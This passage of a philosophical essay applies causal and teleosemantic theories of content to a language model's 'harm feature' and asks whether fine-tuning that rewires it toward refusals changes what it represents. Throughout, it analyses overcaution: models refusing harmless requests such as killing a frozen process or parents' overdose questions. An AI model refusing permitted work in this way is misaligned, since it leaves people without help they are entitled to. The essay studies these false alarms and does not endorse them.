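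Stampe allowed for error by counting only causes that operate under normal conditions. One tree ring represents one year of growth because trees add one ring a year in normal weather, though a drought may prevent it. This works fairly well for perception, where we can exclude conditions such as dim light and fog. But a programmer's question about a frozen process is a normal request in plain English. If we call it abnormal because the feature responds to it by mistake, we have assumed the content we set out to explain.

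Dretske proposed that a state gets its content during a learning period. A child learns the concept of a bird from examples and corrections, and later points at an airplane and says "bird". The child's state developed to carry information about birds, so its content is "bird". It therefore misrepresents the airplane. Fodor objects that if an airplane had appeared during the lessons, the child would have said "bird" then too. If we count what would have happened, the lessons linked the state to birds or airplanes, not just birds. Dretske could reply that the teacher would have corrected the child, but then the teacher's intentions would determine the content, and a causal theory is supposed to explain content without presupposing any.

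The objection is less damaging for a network, where training makes corrections using an automatic measure of error. Still, if the content depends on what training would correct, it does not depend on correlation alone. Dretske's later theory, on which learning recruits a state to do a job, is closer to this view.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor looked for a solution that needs neither a teacher nor a history. The proposal, which Fodor first published in 1987, is that a state's content is the cause on which all its other causes depend. Foxes sometimes make people think "dog", but only because dogs do. Following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the conditions, the harm feature represents harmfulness if:

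1. it is a law that harmful requests activate the feature;
2. whatever else activates it does so only because harmful requests do, and not the other way round;
3. this dependence holds now, and isn't merely a fact about how the network learned.

On this view, "kill a frozen process" activates the feature only because it resembles requests to kill people. If harmful requests stopped activating the feature, the false alarms would stop too. But if the network learned in training to tell the two kinds of request apart, harmful requests would still activate the feature. Its content is therefore "harmful", and the false alarms are errors.

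Cummins doubts that the two halves of this claim can be true together. Cummins's own example is a person who mistakes shrews for mice because they look alike. In our case, suppose that harmful and harmless requests both activate the feature through their alarming wording. The theory needs claim 1, "if harmful requests didn't activate the feature, the false alarms wouldn't occur", to be true. It needs claim 2, "if the false alarms didn't occur, harmful requests wouldn't activate the feature", to be false. Whether they are depends on which link we imagine breaking:

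| Broken link | Claim 1 (should be true) | Claim 2 (should be false) |
|---|---|---|
| From alarming wording to the feature | True | True |
| From the requests named in the claim's "if" clause to alarming wording | False | False |

To get the right answer for both claims, we have to break a different link for each. Cummins grants that Fodor could write this into the definition, and he has no decisive argument against doing so. But he objects that the resulting formula would give the right contents without explaining why those are the contents. That seems a fair complaint, since we would choose which links to break by already knowing which answer we want.

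The third condition raises a further problem in a network with fixed weights. "Kill" probably affects the feature because the word often accompanied harm in the training text, but once training ends, the connection from the word to the feature no longer depends on that association. If the feature depends entirely on wording, the dependence is reversed, because harmful requests activate the feature only by containing alarming words. The theory would then imply that the feature's content is "alarmingly worded". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem with thoughts about dogs, which the theory might treat as representing the look of a dog.

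Steering, in which interpretability researchers set a feature's value by hand, creates another exception. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that an electrode could trigger a brain state whether or not dogs ever do, which violates the second condition. Researchers routinely do the equivalent when they steer a model. Fodor can reply, as Cohen explains in *Information and Content*, that the conditions are only sufficient for content, so a feature that fails them might still represent something, but we couldn't use the theory to determine what.

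A change of use can't directly alter the asymmetry, because all three conditions concern what activates the feature. Rewiring later layers leaves the earlier weights unchanged, so the dependences among the feature's causes stay the same. But a new use can affect those causes indirectly. A chat model processes its own replies, so a refusal that the feature triggers becomes part of the text and may influence the feature at later tokens. Developers who see the model refuse to explain how to kill a process may also train it so that such harmless requests no longer activate the feature. If harmful requests still activated it afterwards, this would show that one link can survive without the other, as Fodor requires. In both situations, however, the feature's causes have changed, and a causal theorist would say that the model has been partly Retuned.

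### Stable labels without errors

The main practical advantage of a causal theory is that researchers can check whether a feature's label still applies without tracing what later layers do with the feature. If they know what activated the feature before fine-tuning, they can test whether the same inputs activate it afterwards. If so, the label still applies. Cao and colleagues' frozen probes lost little accuracy at the end of the request in models that had largely stopped refusing. If those probes read a representation of harm, a causal theorist can conclude that the models still represent harm, with the same content as before.

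But the researcher also wants to call the 40 false alarms mistakes, and a record of what activated the feature doesn't justify that. The record contains 220 activations, and we call 40 of them errors because we have already chosen the label "harmful". *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) reports that philosophers widely consider causal and informational relations insufficient for content, and that this is partly why many add a state's history to the theory.

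A reader of *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about interpretability, suggested that a state is mistaken when it leads to bad predictions, a standard that doesn't depend on history. If the harm feature made the model expect a story about murder after the question about the frozen process, the feature would have been wrong. This test is attractive for a system that learned by predicting text, but it judges the feature by its effects, so rewiring could change what counts as an error, and the label would no longer be reliable. Karen Neander's theory avoids this problem by basing the standard on the function of the mechanism that produces the state, which keeps content tied to what causes the state.

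## Is content fixed by the mechanism that produces a signal or by the one that uses it?

Neander's theory is a form of teleosemantics, the view that content depends on functions. In the usual etiological sense, a thing's function is whatever past things of its kind did that led selection to preserve them. A thing can therefore have a function it fails to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pineal gland that is too damaged to secrete melatonin but still has the function of secreting it. Similarly, if the harm feature's function is to be active on harmful requests, its activity on a question about a frozen process is a failure, however regularly it happens.

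Teleosemanticists disagree about which mechanism's function determines a signal's content. The earlier layers that activate the harm feature are its producer, and the later layers that respond to it are its consumer. In the Rewired case, training changes the consumer's response from predicting words to refusing, and leaves the producer unchanged. Suppose that training can give functions to parts of a network, much as natural selection gives them to organs. Then the feature's content should stay the same after the rewiring if it depends on the producer's function, but may change if it depends on the consumer's.

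### What the producer responds to

Neander starts from what she calls response functions. In her sense, a system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something. Suppose a visual system responds to red by going into a certain state, and evolution favoured the system partly for doing so. The state then represents red, because the system has the function of responding to red by going into that state.

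The standard example in this literature is the frog, which feeds itself by darting out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Its visual system is sensitive to size, darkness and motion but not to nutritional value, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no frog ever had. On Neander's theory, the frog's visual state therefore represents something small, dark and moving. Frogs benefit from catching such things only because many of these things are food, but the theory doesn't include that fact in the content.

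Light from the fly also causes the state, so Neander has to explain why the state doesn't represent light. She argues that selection favoured a visual system that responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the reverse.

In the Rewired case, the earlier layers respond to the same texts before and after the change, so the harm feature keeps its content. A researcher can keep the old label, as on a causal theory, but can also call some activations errors. Steered activations, an awkward exception to Fodor's conditions, are a clear example. A steered feature misrepresents the text because it is active without the cause that the earlier layers have the function of responding to.

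However, the label that survives may be "alarming wording" rather than "harmful". If the earlier layers respond to alarming wording, that is what the feature represents, and the label correctly describes the frozen process. Likewise, the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a small, dark, moving thing that isn't food. A frog with a damaged thalamus does make mistakes, since it will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. So Neander's theory allows errors, but they tend to be breakdowns, whereas the false alarms that trouble developers mostly come from networks that work as training left them.

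Harmfulness is also hard for a state to respond to, because whether a request is harmful depends largely on what someone would do with the answer, and events that haven't happened yet can't activate a feature. The asymmetry might imply that the feature represents the writer's wish to hurt somebody rather than the words, since that wish helped to cause the words. But people sometimes ask for dangerous things innocently, so "the writer means harm" and "this request is harmful" are different contents. Millikan raises a similar difficulty when she observes that no tomorrow ever caused a thought about tomorrow. Neander can answer that her theory covers only sensory and perceptual representations. It is unclear whether a feature in the middle layers of a language model is close enough to perception to count.

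### What the consumer needs

*Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Millikan, 1990) uses the example of a male hoverfly, which hovers in one place and darts after any female that passes. It also darts after pebbles, distant birds and midges, and only very occasionally after a female. Its chasing mechanism still has the purpose of bringing males and females together, because that past effect explains why hoverflies still have the mechanism. Chasing pebbles, however often it happened, did not help preserve the mechanism.

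In Millikan's theory, a signal's content depends on its consumer, the system that uses it. The signal represents the condition that had to hold for the consumer to perform its function in the normal way, meaning the way it worked on the past occasions that explain its survival. In the frog, the consumer is the system that moves the tongue, and its function is to provide food. It did this for the frog's ancestors only when there was food where the signal indicated. The signal therefore represents frog food at that place and time, even though nutritional value has never caused the signal, and a frog that snaps at a speck of dirt has made a mistake.

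In the Rewired case, the later layers first used the harm feature to predict text, and this worked when the feature was active roughly when the text was about harming someone. After rewiring, they use it to refuse. In one common form of fine-tuning, human raters judge a model's answers, and training rewards the kinds of answer they prefer. Refusals survived because training rewarded them, so for the new use to succeed, the request had to be one that training rewarded refusing. On Millikan's theory, that condition becomes the feature's content, although the feature responds to exactly the same inputs as before.

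The change also alters which activations are mistakes. Suppose a user pastes in a murder scene from a novel and asks the model to correct the punctuation, and the harm feature activates. This activation would have been correct before the rewiring, because the text is about harming someone, but it is a mistake afterwards, because raters would want the model to correct the punctuation.

Critics object that this method makes contents absurdly specific. A fly feeds a frog only if the fly isn't infected and no crow is standing nearby, so perhaps the frog's state represents uninfected food in the absence of crows. Similarly, refusals earned rewards only if the rater was paying attention and the software recorded the score. Millikan replies that a signal could have such a specific content only if its producer had the function of tracking those conditions, which requires the producer to receive information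 about them. Nothing that reaches the frog's eye carries information about infections, so on this view the frog's state doesn't represent the food as uninfected.

This reply works for the inattentive rater, because the text of a request contains no information about who will later judge the answer or how carefully. It doesn't exclude raters' preferences in general, because raters tend to object to the same kinds of request, so the text carries a good deal of information about what they want refused. The reply also gives the producer a part in determining content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this departs from Millikan's original theory, which many readers took to make content depend on the consumer alone, though Millikan rejects this interpretation.

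### The specific job of refusing

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, also starts from the consumer, but defines the consumer's function more narrowly. When a consumer whose purpose is to achieve some end responds to a representation with a behaviour, the representation stands for the condition that ensures the behaviour brings about that end. Vervet monkeys look up when they hear one of their alarm calls. Looking up helps them if there is an eagle, so the call means "eagle", even if most of these calls are responses to clouds and airplanes.

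A harm feature could be like the monkeys' call. In the earlier example, when only 1% of requests were harmful, about 15% of the feature's activations were on harmful requests. On Papineau's theory, the feature could still represent harm, provided that training kept the refusals because of that 15%. Papineau thinks Neander wrongly assumes that unhelpful surroundings alone can't make a healthy animal misrepresent something. If Papineau is right, a network that works exactly as training left it can still make mistakes about unusual requests.

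The content then depends on the end, E, and most mechanisms have a series of ends. The frog's tongue catches an insect, which reaches the stomach, which supplies nutrients, which help the frog to reproduce. To choose among these ends, Papineau borrows Neander's idea of a specific function, the most immediate effect that a component is supposed to produce when we treat it as a single unit. The heart's specific function is to pump blood, so the heart hasn't malfunctioned if the lungs fail and no oxygen circulates. The specific function of the frog's prey-catching system is to catch flying insects, so the frog's state represents a flying insect.

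A refusal also has a series of effects. The model declines, so it gives no dangerous help, so the rater approves, so training strengthens the behaviour. We could take any of the first three as the specific function:

| End of the refusal mechanism | Condition that ensures success |
|---|---|
| To decline | None, since refusing is already declining |
| To withhold dangerous help | Answering the request would give dangerous help |
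| To win the rater's approval | The rater wants the model to refuse |

If the refusal mechanism's purpose is to decline, it succeeds whatever the request is, so this use gives the feature no content. Papineau's way of assigning fault favours the view that its purpose is to withhold dangerous help, on which the feature's content is close to "harmful". When a model declines to explain how to make a bomb and a careless rater marks it down, the refusal mechanism has still done its job, just as the heart has done its job when the lungs fail.

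The comparison with the heart has a weakness, however. Training also strengthened refusals of harmless requests that raters disliked. If there were many such refusals, "winning approval" is a better description of what training kept the mechanism for than "withholding dangerous help". Whether the feature means "harmful" or "the rater wants a refusal" would then depend partly on how often the raters were wrong.

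The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more demanding theory that Papineau developed for creatures with beliefs and desires. On this theory, a belief is true under the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires it works with. If hunger and a certain belief send me to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge. I also need to know where the fridge is, so Papineau compares the different sets of beliefs in which the same belief occurs to find what it contributes. Someone could similarly compare the different combinations of features that lead to refusal. But this version works only if we already know the content of some desires, and it is doubtful whether a language model has desires.

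### Red things and predators

The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called the kimu to show that use-based theories of content go wrong. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the kimu who have it are up on the hill.

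On Neander's theory, the brain state represents red, while on Millikan's it represents the absence of snorf, because climbing the hill helped only if no snorf were there. Pietroski finds Millikan's answer incredible, since living kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognize one. If someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them.

Both theories predict that the kimu will run to the flag and die, though. On Neander's theory, they correctly see that something is red, while on Millikan's they misrepresent a dangerous place as safe. Similarly, a model's refusal to explain how to kill a frozen process can show that alarming wording activates the harm feature, but a defender of Millikan will call that activation a mistake.

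Millikan accepts the conclusion about the kimu and distinguishes what a state represents from what causes it. A tortoise may be able to think that there is food in a certain direction, even though nutritional value is invisible. Carolyn Price, who holds a similar theory, adds that content should make sense of behaviour, and that wanting to avoid snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see red.

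The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies to Price. The first is that a content about surface features may be enough to make behaviour reasonable, since someone may climb a hill just because they want to see red. The second is that content in cognitive science may not be meant to make behaviour reasonable, because cognitive science tries to explain how capacities work. Theories of vision generally hold that the brain represents an object's surface features before its deeper properties, so a content that skips the surface features doesn't suit those theories. Researchers who trace how a network gets from words to a refusal need the same kind of explanation. The content "raters want this refused" explains little about what the earlier layers compute, though it may help someone else understand why the model refuses at all.

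Papineau's answer to Pietroski bears more directly on rewiring. He suggests that we find "red" a natural reading because we imagine that the kimu have general-purpose vision, which could also help them find apples or avoid blood. If the state served many purposes, the condition for all those behaviours to succeed might well be that something is red. But if it only ever sends the kimu up hills, "no snorf" isn't such a strange reading.

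On this view, if refusal replaces every earlier use of the harm feature in the Rewired case, the feature's content moves toward whatever makes refusals succeed. If refusal joins other uses, such as predicting how a story continues or answering questions about danger, the raters' preferences explain only the success of refusal, and harm is a better candidate for the condition that all the uses need. The reply-inversion task is some evidence that the feature has several uses, at least in the models where steering along the harm direction changed the answers as well as causing refusals. But training may never have selected an effect that appears only under steering, in which case the effect wouldn't count toward the feature's function.

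### Why training recruited the feature

Dretske's later theory, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), holds that content depends on both how a signal is produced and how it is used. The things a state indicates are its possible contents, and its actual content is the one that explains why the state came to control behaviour.

Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the theory with a rat in a box that has a light and a bar. From the beginning, the rat has an internal state that occurs when the light is on but has no connection with pressing the bar. Eventually the rat happens to press the bar while the light is on, and food arrives. Pressing brings food only when the light is on, so over many trials the state comes to cause pressing.

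Dretske distinguishes the triggering cause of the rat's behavior from its structuring cause. The triggering cause of a particular press is that the light came on. The structuring cause explains why the rat's internal state leads to pressing rather than to some other movement. The state came to cause pressing because it indicated that the light was on, and pressing at such times brought food. When learning recruits a state to cause a movement because the state indicates some condition, the state acquires the function of indicating that condition and from then on represents it. If the state later occurs when the light is off, it misrepresents the light as being on.

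The Rewired case is much like the rat's. The harm feature already indicates several conditions, and fine-tuning recruits it to cause refusals. After fine-tuning, its content is whichever of those conditions explains why it was recruited. Pretraining presumably also recruited the feature, for prediction, so its content changes if a different condition explains the second recruitment and otherwise stays the same. Any new content must be something the feature already indicated.

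When a state indicates several conditions at once, it is hard to say which of them explains its recruitment. In Stich (1990), *Building Belief*, one switch turns on the light and closes a second switch, which connects the bar to the food. The rat's state indicates that the light is on, that both switches are closed, and that pressing the bar will produce food. Stich is willing to rule out remote conditions, such as the city's power grid working, but sees no way to choose among the rest.

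Another of Stich's examples closely parallels the harm feature. Fido's owner, Clyde, beats him when drunk. Being drunk also makes Clyde fumble with the door lock, so Fido learns to hide in the basement when he hears fumbling. Fido's internal state indicates that there is a fumbling sound, that Clyde is drunk, and that Fido will be beaten unless he hides. For the harm feature, the corresponding conditions are that the request is worded alarmingly, that it is harmful, and that training will penalize the model unless it refuses.

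What a state indicates can also be unclear, because it depends on the surroundings. Birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul, and therefore also avoid viceroys, which look like monarchs. A bird's internal state indicates monarchs where there are no viceroys, and "monarch or viceroy" where both are common. Stich imagines a region where viceroys become gradually rarer from one end to the other, and finds no principled point at which the indicated content changes. Fine-tuning data can vary in the same way. A feature that responds to alarming wording may indicate harm perfectly within data that contain no harmless questions about killing computer processes, but not within data that contain thousands. If the data contain five, it is unclear on Dretske's theory whether the feature indicates harm.

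Even if we could determine the feature's content, that content might not explain why the feature triggers refusals. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, observes that a state acquires the function of indicating a condition only once it already causes the movement. The function therefore can't explain why the state came to cause the movement. The earlier fact that the state indicated the condition explains this instead.

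This objection goes further for a network. Each weight update depends on how active the feature was on particular examples, what the model did and how much reward followed. The connection between the feature and refusal was shaped by the many examples where the feature was active and refusing earned a reward. Whether the feature also met a strict definition of indication made no further difference to the weights.

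According to Ludwig, Dretske responded that a state's content still helps us identify the explanatory facts. Ludwig wonders why we shouldn't then cite those facts directly. For interpretability, identifying them through content may be good enough, because "this feature represents harm" is much shorter than a history of the training data. But the label then explains nothing that a complete history wouldn't.

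Ludwig also objects that a belief can lead to many different behaviours, depending on what else the person believes and wants. If a belief gets its content by coming to cause one kind of movement, that content can't explain why the belief later causes another. The same problem arises for the harm feature. Pretraining recruited it to predict text, and that recruitment doesn't explain the refusals, whatever content the feature acquired from it. To explain them, Dretske needs a second recruitment, even if the feature's content stays the same.

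### Harmful, or disapproved of by raters?

"Harmful" and "disapproved of by raters" are hard to separate because the two properties usually occur together in training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls difficulties like this functional indeterminacy. Some arise because two properties always coincide where selection took place, as they would if every small, dark, moving thing near a frog were a fly. Others arise because several properties contributed to the same success at different points in a causal chain. For example, an altered haemoglobin might increase antelopes' oxygen uptake, which lets them climb to higher pasture and so improves their diet. Selection would favour all of these effects together.

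Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, uses some simple probability to show why counting past benefits doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a mechanism is on or off, and F is a property that it might have the function of indicating. The average benefit of the mechanism is

P(F) × [P(on | F) w(on | F) + P(off | F) w(off | F)] + P(not F) × [P(on | not F) w(on | not F) + P(off | not F) w(off | not F)]

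where each w is the average benefit in that situation. Martínez imagines a creature that grabs orange, round things, most of which are peaches. The total comes out the same whether F is "peach" or "orange and round", because changing F only sorts the same meals under different headings.

We can apply this to the earlier invented sample of 1,000 requests, in which the harm feature is active on 180 harmful requests and 40 harmless ones. Suppose these 220 are the only alarmingly worded requests in the sample, and the model refuses exactly when the feature is active. Raters want it to refuse 170 of the 180 harmful requests and 10 of the 40 harmless ones. Those 10 harmless requests might be questions from worried parents about overdoses, which the raters wrongly consider dangerous. The model gains a point for each refusal the raters want, loses a point for each one they don't, and scores zero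 for answering.

| What the feature is supposed to indicate | Correct activations | Average reward for these | False alarms | Average reward for these | Average over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming wording | 220 | 0.64 | 0 | – | 0.14 |
| Harm | 180 | 0.89 | 40 | −0.50 | 0.14 |
| Raters want a refusal | 180 | 1.00 | 40 | −1.00 | 0.14 |

The last column is the same in every row, so we can't use the total reward to determine what the feature represents. The other columns show why theories based on how a signal is produced disagree with theories based on how it is used. Alarming wording matches the feature's activity perfectly, and Neander's theory tends to assign contents of this kind. The raters' wishes match the rewards perfectly, and Millikan's theory tends to assign those. Harm, the label researchers usually choose, matches neither the activity nor the rewards perfectly.

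Whether the feature represents "harm" or "raters want a refusal" affects whether 20 of the 220 activations are correct. Ten are on the parents' questions, and these are false alarms if the feature represents harm but correct if it represents what raters want refused. The other ten are on harmful requests that the raters wanted the model to answer, and these are correct on the first reading and false alarms on the second. A developer who believes that the feature represents harm will see its activation on the parents' questions as a fault in the feature, whereas on the second reading the feature is accurate and the fault lies with the raters.

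Martínez proposes that a signal's content is the kind of thing whose nature explains why the candidate properties occur together, rather than any one of those candidates. Peaches are such a kind, since what makes something a peach also tends to make it orange, round and nutritious. The proposal gives some support to "harmful", because the danger of a request can explain both its alarming wording and the raters' disapproval. But harmful requests are less alike than peaches. Requests for malware, poison and insults for a classmate may have little in common except that people object to them. If so, the raters' standards would explain why the properties occur together better than any shared nature would.

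Another option is to accept that some representations have no fully determinate content. The philosopher Karl Bergman defends this view by comparison with vagueness. There may be no exact point at which someone becomes bald, but many people clearly are or aren't. If the harm feature's content is indeterminate only between "harmful" and "raters want a refusal", then 170 activations are clearly correct, 30 are clearly mistakes, and the remaining 20 have no definite status. A developer could accept this much indeterminacy. But if "alarmingly worded" is also an acceptable reading, all 220 activations are correct on at least one reading, so none is clearly a mistake.

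## Can later training replace the function that earlier training gave a feature?

A theory that bases content on past selection has to specify which part of the past counts. In the Rewired case, the harm feature first helped a model predict text, and fine-tuning then rewarded the refusals that the feature triggers. The feature may have both functions if all of this history counts, but if only the latest part counts, triggering refusals may have replaced predicting text as its function.

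### The emu's wing

Emus' ancestors could fly, and natural selection favoured their wings for that reason, but flight no longer seems to be the function of an emu's wings. If all past selection counted towards a trait's function, every living emu would have a pair of malfunctioning wings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed "modern history" theories in 1993 and 1994, on which recent selection determines a trait's function.

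Recent selection can maintain a trait without changing it. When every member of a species has the trait, selection may still remove new mutations that damage it. But if no such mutations arise for a while, selection has nothing to remove. The philosopher Peter Schwartz therefore suggested adding, in 1999, that a trait keeps its function through such a period as long as it is still useful.

A deployed model is always in such a period, because its weights stop varying when training ends. If "recent" meant the last few months, the model's features would gradually lose their functions even though the model still worked exactly as before. A modern-history theory of networks therefore has to define "recent" relative to the end of training, or adopt something like Schwartz's supplement. The supplement doesn't specify what a feature has to be useful for, which might be keeping the model's error low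 by the standard used in training or helping the people who use the model.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, discusses a "very modern history" theory of functions. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarizes Shea's list of processes that can stabilize a behaviour, which includes natural selection, the behaviour's contribution to an individual's survival, and learning from feedback. The last two can happen within one lifetime, so an animal's behaviour can acquire a function that its ancestors' behaviour never had.

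Reading is a likely example. Literate people have an area in the left visual cortex that responds strongly to written words. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people couldn't read, so the area is very unlikely to have evolved for reading. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene argues that learning to read recycles cortex that already helped people recognize other shapes, such as objects and faces. If learning can give a brain area a function, this area now has the function of recognizing words. That doesn't mean it has lost its older functions, since a reader may still use it to recognize objects.

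### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

These theories describe animals, so we need to know whether training resembles selection closely enough to give functions to the parts of a network. Networks learn by gradient descent. For each weight w, the training program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, a number that measures the model's error. It then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

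w → w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The process changes a single network, and nothing reproduces or dies.

Garson (2016) argues in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* that functions don't require reproduction. An animal learning by trial and error might run, jump and pull a lever, get food only from pulling the lever, and pull it more often afterwards. Several philosophers already accept that such learning creates functions, though it is debatable whether the animal copies its earlier behaviour or just retains a disposition. Synapses, the connections between neurons, clearly don't copy themselves, but some last longer than others. On Garson's theory, a trait's function is any activity that helped it multiply or persist better than its alternatives within a population.

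Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, also drops the requirement of a population. A lock with 23 wheels, each showing a letter, illustrates how selection can work without one. Spinning all the wheels at random once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to produce the right sequence. If each correct letter stays in place while the others spin again, the search takes no more than about ten minutes on average. Correct letters accumulate even though there is only one lock. Arthur's conditions for cumulative selection are that a system varies, some of its states last longer than others, and each state resembles the one before in how well it lasts. A network under training meets them because updates vary the weights, weights with a low loss change more slowly, and a small learning rate prevents large jumps. Arthur includes this application mostly to stimulate ideas.

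| Process | What varies | What favours a variant | How it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Traits in a population | Effects on survival and reproduction | Offspring inherit it |
| Trial-and-error learning | Behaviours that an animal tries | Reward | The animal repeats it |
| Synapse selection | Connections in a brain | Effects that help a connection persist | The connection stays in place |
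| Pretraining | Weights, from one update to the next | Better prediction of the next token | Later updates change it little |
| Reinforcement learning | Answers that the model produces | Reward | Updates make similar answers likelier |

Mutations arise blindly, whereas gradient descent calculates which change will help. Arthur replies that selective breeding also directs variation. The comparison is imperfect, since a breeder chooses among actual animals, while in pretraining the program never tries out the changes it avoids. Fine-tuning with human feedback fits better, because a rewarded refusal is an actual variant that did better than other answers, much like pulling the lever.

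Whether gradient descent deserves the name matters less than whether it can do what theories of function need selection to do. Garson wants a theory to separate functions from lucky accidents, to explain why a trait exists, and to allow for malfunction. Take a single connection with weight w, from the harm feature to a unit z that promotes refusal. In the simplest case,

∂L/∂w = f × ∂L/∂z

where f is the feature's strength. Suppose that η is 0.01, that f is 2 on some request, and that raising z would lower the loss at a rate of 0.5. The update then adds 0.01 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.01 to w. On requests where the feature is inactive, f is 0 and w doesn't change.

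The connection therefore exists because refusing reduced the loss on requests that activated the feature. This explains why the connection exists by citing its effects, and it excludes side effects that didn't affect the loss, such as a more formal tone. It also sets a standard that the connection may later fail to meet. Garson intends the theory for biological traits and doesn't claim that it covers artifacts, but these reasons for accepting it also apply to networks.

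### When the old use continues

Suppose that after fine-tuning, the harm feature triggers refusals and still helps the model predict how a crime story continues. Garson allows a trait to have several functions, so the feature can gain the new function without losing the old one. But on a modern-history theory, the old use remains a function only if fine-tuning maintained it.

We can't tell whether it did so just by checking whether the old connection changed. If the connection's weight, v, stayed the same throughout fine-tuning, changing it might have made the model worse at its new task, or it might have had no bearing on that task. When the loss has no slope at v, we can separate these possibilities with the approximation

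L(v + d) ≈ L(v) + ½cd²

where L is the fine-tuning loss, d is a small change in v, and c measures how sharply the loss rises on either side. If c is positive, training would have corrected a change in v, just as selection removes mutations that damage a useful organ. Schwartz's supplement helps here, because v may have varied so little that training never had anything to correct. If c is 0, the old use resembles the emu's wing. The wing has shrunk, though, whereas an unused connection keeps its full strength unless the training method also shrinks idle weights. So the harm feature might go on predicting crime stories perfectly well although prediction was no longer its function.

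Developers often maintain old uses deliberately. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* notes, fine-tuning with human feedback maximizes reward while keeping the model reasonably close to its original behaviour. Developers commonly do this by maximizing

reward − β × (distance from the original model's predictions)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty helps to preserve connections that affect the model's ordinary predictions. But it preserves them for matching the original model, whether or not the original model predicted real text correctly, so even here the function may have shifted slightly.

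When a feature has two maintained uses, its activity can be correct for one and mistaken for the other. For example, the harm feature's activity on the murder scene with faulty punctuation may be a correct basis for predicting the story but a mistaken one for refusing. These judgments don't contradict each other if the feature has content only relative to a use. A researcher would then need either a separate label for each use or a single content that explains the success of both.

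### What did fine-tuning reward refusals for?

If triggering refusals is the feature's new function, its new content depends on what made refusals succeed. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* shows why success differs between the two stages of training. Suppose Poland moved its capital but the statistics of human writing hardly changed. "Warsaw" would still be a good answer for a model whose task is to predict text, but not for one whose task is to tell the truth. Raters who look for accuracy penalize an answer for being false, even when people are likely to write it and pretraining wouldn't penalize it.

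*The Vector Grounding Problem*, by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, concludes that fine-tuning can give a model's internal states functions that concern the world outside text. Its main example is fine-tuning for accuracy, but it says the same of harmlessness, because avoiding harmful outputs requires sensitivity to what they might cause. Its claim about pretraining is more tentative. A network trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello developed directions that encode the state of the board. Tracking the board was an efficient way to predict moves, and when researchers altered these directions, the predicted moves changed to match.

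Pretraining might produce a representation of harm in a similar way. People can word a request for poison in many ways, and a model could predict what follows more efficiently by tracking what those wordings have in common. But Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pretraining to give states such content only in limited domains, and harm has no equivalent of Othello's fixed pieces and exact rules. On their view, the harm feature may have represented something about language at first, and acquired content about harm only when fine-tuning rewarded harmlessness.

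*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, also holds that fine-tuning changes content, but disagrees about what the content becomes. According to the paper, a pretrained model's features represent which words tend to appear together (co-occurrence statistics), and fine-tuning redirects them toward the beliefs people express in texts and in their annotations of a model's outputs.

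The two views differ on the worried parents' questions about overdoses. The feature misrepresents these questions if it represents harm, but it is correct if it represents what people believe to be harmful. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a later post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also suggest that a model's contents might not match any human concept. A feature may track whatever helped with prediction and reward, in which case neither "harmful" nor "believed to be harmful" would describe it exactly.

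Harm affects the weights only through the raters' judgements, including the mistaken ones, which is one reason to think the harm feature represents human beliefs. But those judgements also affect the weights only indirectly. In the usual form of this training, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' preferences and then supplies the rewards. Given its scores, the raters' beliefs make no further difference to the update. If the last link in this causal chain determined content, the harm feature would represent that the reward model gives refusals a high score. So anyone who thinks the feature represents human beliefs needs another reason for choosing them over the reward model's scores.

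Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, doubts that training on text can give a model its own functions concerning the world. Cojocariu accepts that gradient descent selects, but points out that the frog that represents a fly also needs to eat it, and goes hungry if its fly detector is faulty. A language model's training, by contrast, rewards acceptable text, and any connection between that text and the world comes from the raters. Cojocariu compares the model to a map drawn from other maps, and imagines settlers taking a model trained on Earth to Mars. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until its training data includes text by people living on Mars.

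The Mars example doesn't show that the model's states lack content. On a theory like Millikan's, a frog's visual system still represents food even though it doesn't adjust when an experimenter replaces its flies with pellets. Cojocariu also contrasts detection, where the frog's signal stops when someone takes the fly away, with a link that comes only from other people's encounters with the world. The harm feature comes closer to detection than a feature for fire does, because a request is text and the feature's activity stops when we remove the request. The objection applies more strongly to what makes a request harmful, since the model has only read about the consequences.

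Coelho Mollo and Millière reply to worries of this kind that most people's thoughts about enriched uranium depend on other people, yet are still about uranium. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also finds nothing unusual in indirect causal links, and says the difficulty is whether a model's functions concern the world. Cojocariu could answer that people who learn about uranium from others have already encountered many other things directly. But even a borrowed standard of success can change. If developers fine-tuned the model again with stricter raters, refusals would succeed under different conditions, and a historical theory would still have to say whether the feature's content had changed too.

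### A connection written by hand

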